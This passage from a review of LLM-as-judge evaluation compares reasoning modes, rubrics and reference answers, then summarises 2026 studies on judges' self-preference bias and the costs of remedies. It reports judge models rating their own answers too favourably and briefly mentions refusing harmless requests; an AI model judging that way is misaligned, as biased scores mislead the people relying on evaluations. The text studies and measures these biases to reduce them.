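| None | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Repeated runs, combined | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven judged examples | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning mode | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

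Turning on the reasoning mode improved the judge more than twice as much as giving it seven examples, and used less than a quarter of the compute. Providing a reference answer came second, but its compute figure almost certainly excludes what Claude Sonnet 3.5 used to write the answer. Reasoning helped most on difficult pairs. It corrected a wrong verdict on 22.5% of hard chat pairs and made a correct verdict wrong on 4.0%, compared with 2.7% and 1.8% on ordinary chat. Jayarao and colleagues therefore suggest using it only for difficult or safety-critical judgments.

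SAGE found little difference between low and high reasoning. The two results are compatible, because Jayarao and colleagues compared some reasoning with none.

Safety was the exception, where a rubric beat reasoning for the two larger models. The safety rubric from Jayarao and colleagues describes a proper refusal and warns against refusing harmless requests, which a model might not work out alone. But they wrote a separate rubric for each subset of RewardBench, and if every question in a subset calls for a refusal, its rubric nearly gives away the answer. This may explain why their rubrics did well on safety when the self-written ones in RubricBench did badly. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on safety questions with either a rubric or reasoning.

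The main comparison doesn't include a reasoning judge with a rubric, so it can't show whether a rubric still helps a judge that reasons. That is the more useful question now that reasoning models are common.

Jayarao and colleagues also repeated some of the CALM tests. With reasoning, the 4B judge kept its verdict on 91.3% of pairs after the answers were swapped, up from 83.4%, and on 91.8% after a claimed majority, up from 86.6%. Its consistency improved on all six tests, including one that only added a harmless remark about volunteering at an animal shelter, so part of the improvement may be a drop in random variation, which they didn't subtract. They also didn't run these tests with rubrics or reference answers, so the robustness results don't show how those aids compare with reasoning.

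### Do criteria reduce self-preference?

A judge that favours its own answers might do so because of an overall impression, such as a familiar style. If so, making it consider specific criteria could reduce the bias. Two studies from 2026 reached different results.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 questions. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs in both orders. Its self-preference is

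β = ρ − ρ₀,

where ρ is the share of pairs with its own answer on which it chose that answer in both orders. ρ₀ is the corresponding share for an answer picked in advance from a pair by two other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest β, 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, so it tended to prefer other models' answers.

Yang and colleagues tested a remedy on four of the models with the highest β. The judge had to say which answer was better on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices became the verdict. They report that β fell by an average of 31.5%. LongCat's β fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three must have been only 10% to 19%, depending on how the paper calculated its average. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, without the five choices, sometimes raised β slightly.

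In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found that criteria had almost no effect. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote which. Ansari and colleagues measured self-preference as the average rank an answer got from the other seven models minus the rank it got from its own. If the other models rank an answer fourth on average and its own model ranks it second, the self-preference is two positions.

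Judges with a five-part rubric placed their own answers 1.22 positions too high on average. On a random sample of 100 of the questions, judges without the rubric placed them 1.26 positions too high. Given the sampling error, the rubric could have reduced self-preference by roughly a tenth, but not by a third.

| | Yang and colleagues | Ansari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges in the comparison | Four with high self-preference | All eight |
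| Task | Choose between two similar answers | Rank eight answers |
| Use of the criteria | A forced choice on each | A score from 0 to 5 on each |
| Final verdict | Majority of the five choices | An overall ranking that may ignore the scores |

The last row suggests the simplest explanation, which is that the criteria determined the verdict in the first study, while in the second a judge could fill in the scores and then rank the answers by its general impression. The rubric seems to have made little difference in the second study, since the rankings with and without it agreed on 91.5% of pairs.

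Making the ranking follow the scores would probably not have removed the bias, however, because the scores can be biased too. When Ansari and colleagues tested 200 simulated doctor-patient consultations, the judges gave their own models higher rubric scores, by 0.25 to 0.30 on a standardized scale.

The 31.5% may also overstate the benefit of criteria, because β falls when a judge merely becomes less consistent. Suppose LongCat started to contradict itself on 30% of the pairs it used to judge consistently, regardless of who wrote the winning answer. Then ρ would fall to 0.519, ρ₀ to 0.304 and β to 0.215, a 30% drop with no change in whose answers it prefers. Forced choices on single criteria can cause such contradictions, as Zarei and colleagues found with summaries. Yang and colleagues checked that the treated judges could still recognize a much better answer, but for close pairs they report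 only β in their main results, not ρ and ρ₀.

Neither study fully separates self-preference from a general preference for certain kinds of answers. A judge that favours long answers and also writes them will score high on both measures, even if it would favour another model's long answer just as much. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length improved its rank by 1.31 places.

In a third study, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) excluded subjective criteria by using only requirements that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or passing a code test. They counted how often a judge passed an answer that failed a requirement, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models.

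On the writing instructions, this ratio was above 1 for 11 of 12 judges, but the difference from 1 was statistically clear for only two. On the coding tests, it was clearly above 1 for most judges, so precise criteria don't prevent self-preference. The highest ratio was 20, for GPT-5. GPT-5 was right on 97% of the tests, so its ratio compares two small error rates, but it stayed high in most groups of similarly difficult cases.

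Pombal and colleagues also gave the same writing criteria to judges that compared two answers and to judges that checked one answer at a time. Self-preference was much stronger in the comparisons. When judges saw only one answer, self-preference was about as low with one overall score as with a mark for each criterion, so removing the rival answer seems to have reduced the bias more than marking the criteria separately. A majority vote of five model families reduced the bias further but didn't eliminate it.

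### What each remedy costs

Six answers to one question make 15 pairs, as in SAGE. The table assumes five criteria wherever the judge considers them in separate calls.

| Method | Calls for six answers |
|---|---|
| Score each answer once | 6 |
| Score each answer, one criterion per call | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| Compare each pair in one order | 15 |
| Compare each pair in both orders | 15 × 2 = 30 |
| Both orders, with one rubric written for the question | 30 + 1 = 31 |
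| Both orders, with a new rubric for every pair | 30 + 15 = 45 |
| Both orders, with a panel of three judges | 30 × 3 = 90 |
| Both orders, one criterion per call | 30 × 5 = 150 |

A rubric written once per question adds the fewest calls, but it lengthens every prompt. If it raises the compute of each comparison as much as the rubrics in the Qwen study did, the 31 calls use about as much compute as 39 plain ones. Turning on the reasoning mode for all 30 comparisons would use about as much as 55 plain ones. A panel or a separate call for each criterion uses far more, although compute for the separate calls rises more slowly than their number because the replies are short.

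The choice of model can affect cost more than the choice of method. At the prices in *Judging the Judges*, using the budget combination on the 15 pairs for one question costs about 1.5 cents with Gemini Flash and about 23 cents with Claude Sonnet 4. For SAGE's 650 questions, that comes to about $10 and $146, respectively.

Google recommended some of the more expensive methods in October 2026. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google advises teams auditing LLM judges to first score the same output several times and treat large differences between the scores as a sign of an ambiguous rubric. They should then compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Finally, they should give each criterion to a separate evaluator and run at least two different models on the same output.

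The first two checks need only a sample of the data, so they take little beyond the experts' time. The third applies to every output. With five criteria and two models, scoring six answers separately takes 60 calls, and comparing every pair in both orders takes 300. Google suggests that agreement between the models can help teams notice a decline in quality without immediate human review, though it can't reveal errors that both models make.
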